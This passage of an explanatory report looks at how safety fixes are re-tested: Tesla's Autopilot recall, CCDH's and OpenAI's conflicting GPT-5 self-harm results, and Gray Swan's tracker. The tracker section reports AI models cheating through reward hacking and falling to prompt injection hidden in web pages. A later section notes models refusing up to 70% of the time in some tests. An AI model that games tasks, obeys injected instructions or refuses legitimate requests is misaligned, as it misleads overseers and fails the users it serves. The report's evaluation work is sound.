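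Almost every car got the update, since nobody had to visit a garage. By January 2026, 2,007,492 cars had received it, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This shows only that Tesla delivered the remedy, and NHTSA had doubts about whether it worked. On April 25, 2024, the day it closed the first investigation, NHTSA opened a second to decide whether the remedy was adequate (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024).

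NHTSA gave its reasons in a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). The agency had found 20 crashes in cars that already had the update: nine frontal collisions, six crashes on slippery roads and five after accidental steering overrides. In tests with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA's test centre found no difference in when the warnings began between cars with and without the update. The new setting for accidental overrides was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers who turned it on could turn it off again while driving. Phil Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that he "struggled to believe" there was much analysis behind the remedy.

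The 20 crashes can't show whether the remedy failed, because two million cars will have some crashes even with a good warning system. A better test is whether the cars crashed less often per mile after the update. NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven each week with and without the update, which would allow that comparison. The crash count may also be too low, because the agency has investigated Tesla for repeatedly reporting crashes late, according to CBT News' *NHTSA probes Tesla over delayed crash reports tied to driver-assistance systems*.

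More than two and a half years after opening the second inquiry, NHTSA does not appear to have announced a conclusion. It has closed other Tesla cases, but that does not always mean a fix worked. In July 2026 it ended an investigation of unexpected braking because of the "low demonstrated hazard", according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). In April it closed an investigation of a feature that moves a parked car by remote control. Tesla had updated the software, and the incidents had caused minor damage and no reported injuries. NHTSA said closing the case did not rule out a defect, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*.

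Tesla's first attempt to fix the Autopilot fault in China evidently did not satisfy the regulator. Tesla updated its steering software there in January 2024, in a recall much like the American one. In September 2026 it began another recall, partly because its cars might still not warn drivers adequately to watch the road. Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Issues Biggest Ever Recall In China* (2026) reports that this part of the recall covered 2.74 million cars built up to December 2025, and that the update would use the cabin camera as well as the existing check on the steering wheel.

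Waymo filed a recall in December 2025 after its driverless cars had driven past stopped school buses. By then, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted five incidents that took place after Waymo said an update had dealt with the problem. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall in November 2026.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4o on self-harm

Outsiders have re-tested several AI products, including facial-analysis software and Grok. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's main model in August 2025, are the hardest to reconcile. OpenAI said GPT-5 responded better to people in distress, but in October the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the campaign group that X had sued, reported in *The Illusion of AI Safety* that it responded worse.

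CCDH gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o the same 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. When asked for the most common methods of self-harm, for example, GPT-5 listed six, while GPT-4o suggested getting help. GPT-5 also encouraged the user to continue the conversation in 99% of its answers, compared with 9% for GPT-4o.

| Comparison | Version of GPT-5 | What the tester measured | GPT-5 compared with GPT-4o |
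|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH, October 2025 | Before the October update | Harmful content in answers to 120 prompts | 53% of answers, up from 43% |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Original | "Non-ideal" answers in mental health emergencies | Over 25% fewer |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Updated on October 3 | Clinicians' ratings of answers about suicide and self-harm | 52% fewer undesired answers |

OpenAI replied that CCDH's study did not reflect the October update, which is a fair point about the last row. OpenAI's own figures suggest that the update made a large difference. In an automated test on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the earlier GPT-5 met the company's standards 77% of the time and the updated one 91%. But the first two rows both describe GPT-5 before the update, so the update can't explain the conflict between them.

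Some of the difference arises because CCDH tested GPT-5 through the API, without some of ChatGPT's protections, such as parental controls. CCDH's result is therefore better evidence of how the model behaves than of what a teenager would have seen in the app.

The two organisations also measured different things. CCDH mostly asked for harmful material and checked whether the model provided it. OpenAI's clinicians judged how well the model responded to someone in distress, using standards that OpenAI had written with expert help. A model could become both more sympathetic to a suicidal user and more willing to write a fictional suicide note. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to give "safe completions", which means answering as helpfully as it safely can instead of refusing. A model that refuses less often gives a tester like CCDH more answers that could be judged harmful.

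Chance may also have contributed to the gap between GPT-5's 63 harmful answers and GPT-4o's 52. If the answers were independent, two equally harmful models would show a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. OpenAI's figures have a different weakness, because it deliberately tested hard cases. If it chose some of them because an older model had answered badly, a new model would tend to look better on them even without a real improvement, since it would fail on different cases.

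CCDH's evidence shows that OpenAI's improvement did not extend to every kind of request, but it does not establish that GPT-5 was more dangerous overall than GPT-4o.

### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

In late 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan began publishing test results for many developers' models in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. The tracker's 17 tests cover faults from reward hacking to ideological bias.

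Of the models whose results UA.News gives, GPT-6.2 Astra did best on reward hacking and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did worst. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of cases, and xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%.

Google did much better on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that within 15 attacks, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg reports a rate of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A customer whose agent will read strangers' emails should therefore choose a different model from a customer who mainly worries about an agent faking its results.

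The failure rate depends heavily on the number of attacks. If each attack had the same independent chance of working, a 94.3% failure rate over 15 attacks would mean that each one had about a 17% chance. A developer that tested Nemotron with one attack per case could then report that it had resisted more than four-fifths of the attacks. The tracker also found that protections against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, which a single attempt would miss.

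Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls their conclusions, but it has commercial ties to companies it ranks. RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure* reports that 11 recent system cards name it as a security evaluator, and that it plans to use some of its new funding to strengthen its relationships with AI developers. Gray Swan also created 12 of the tests with Nvidia. Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism there, but Gray Swan still has a reason not to offend developers it wants as customers.

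So far the tracker compares models at one point in time. If Gray Swan runs comparable tests on each new version, the tracker will show whether developers' fixes work. Developers will be able to prepare for the tests, so Gray Swan would need to keep some of the cases secret.

### What a convincing re-test needs

A re-test should use cases that the developer has not seen. The tester should also repeat the old cases, as OpenAI did when it replayed GAO's requests, to check whether the developer fixed the known failures. The new cases should cover the same fault in different words, languages and lengths of conversation. There also have to be enough of them, because a model that passes 300 cases without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A tester needs about 435 cases for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the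 failure rate from 10% to 5%.

The tester should examine the version on sale, with the same filters and settings that customers get. Testing the model without its filters shows how much protection would remain if someone got past them. Both results are useful if the tester states whether the filters were on.

Someone other than the developer should choose the test cases and grade the answers. When IBM repeated the facial-analysis audit itself, for example, it found a much lower error rate than the outside auditors had. The outsider can be another developer. OpenAI describes how it and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models in 2025 and published the results. A competitor has the skill and the motive to find faults, though it may also want to exaggerate them.

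The same exercise shows why a re-test should measure lost usefulness. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the time in tests for false statements. If OpenAI had counted only false statements, those refusals would have looked like successes. A developer re-testing a safety fix should include harmless requests that resemble the dangerous ones, such as a nurse's question about overdoses, and report how many the model now refuses.

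The tester also has to repeat the test, because AI products keep changing after the fix. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou put 100 sensitive questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%. Attackers also find new methods, so a filter that stops every known attack this month may fail next month even if the product hasn't changed.

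Few re-tests meet all these conditions, partly because they conflict. An outside tester with secret cases may not have access to the exact version on sale, and a tester who publishes the cases for others to check can't use them again. Publishing half the cases and keeping the rest private is a reasonable compromise.

### How often developers publish results

Outsiders can compare a product before and after a fix only if somebody publishes test results for both versions. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese AI companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It could match a published safety result to a specific model for 31 of them (3.6%), and for nine (1.1%) the result was available by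 launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813.

Even if all 31 results came in pairs from successive versions of the same model, they would allow only 15 before-and-after comparisons in almost six years. The percentage may exaggerate the problem somewhat, because a company that releases several sizes of one model might test only the largest. The count also leaves out American companies, so it can't show whether Chinese companies publish less.

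The companies may also have run tests they did not publish. Some Chinese testing takes place outside the companies. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a programme at a research institute linked to the Chinese government, which invited companies to register their models for testing in June and July 2026. The institute planned to issue certificates and publish the results. But registration was voluntary, so a company that expected a bad result could stay away.
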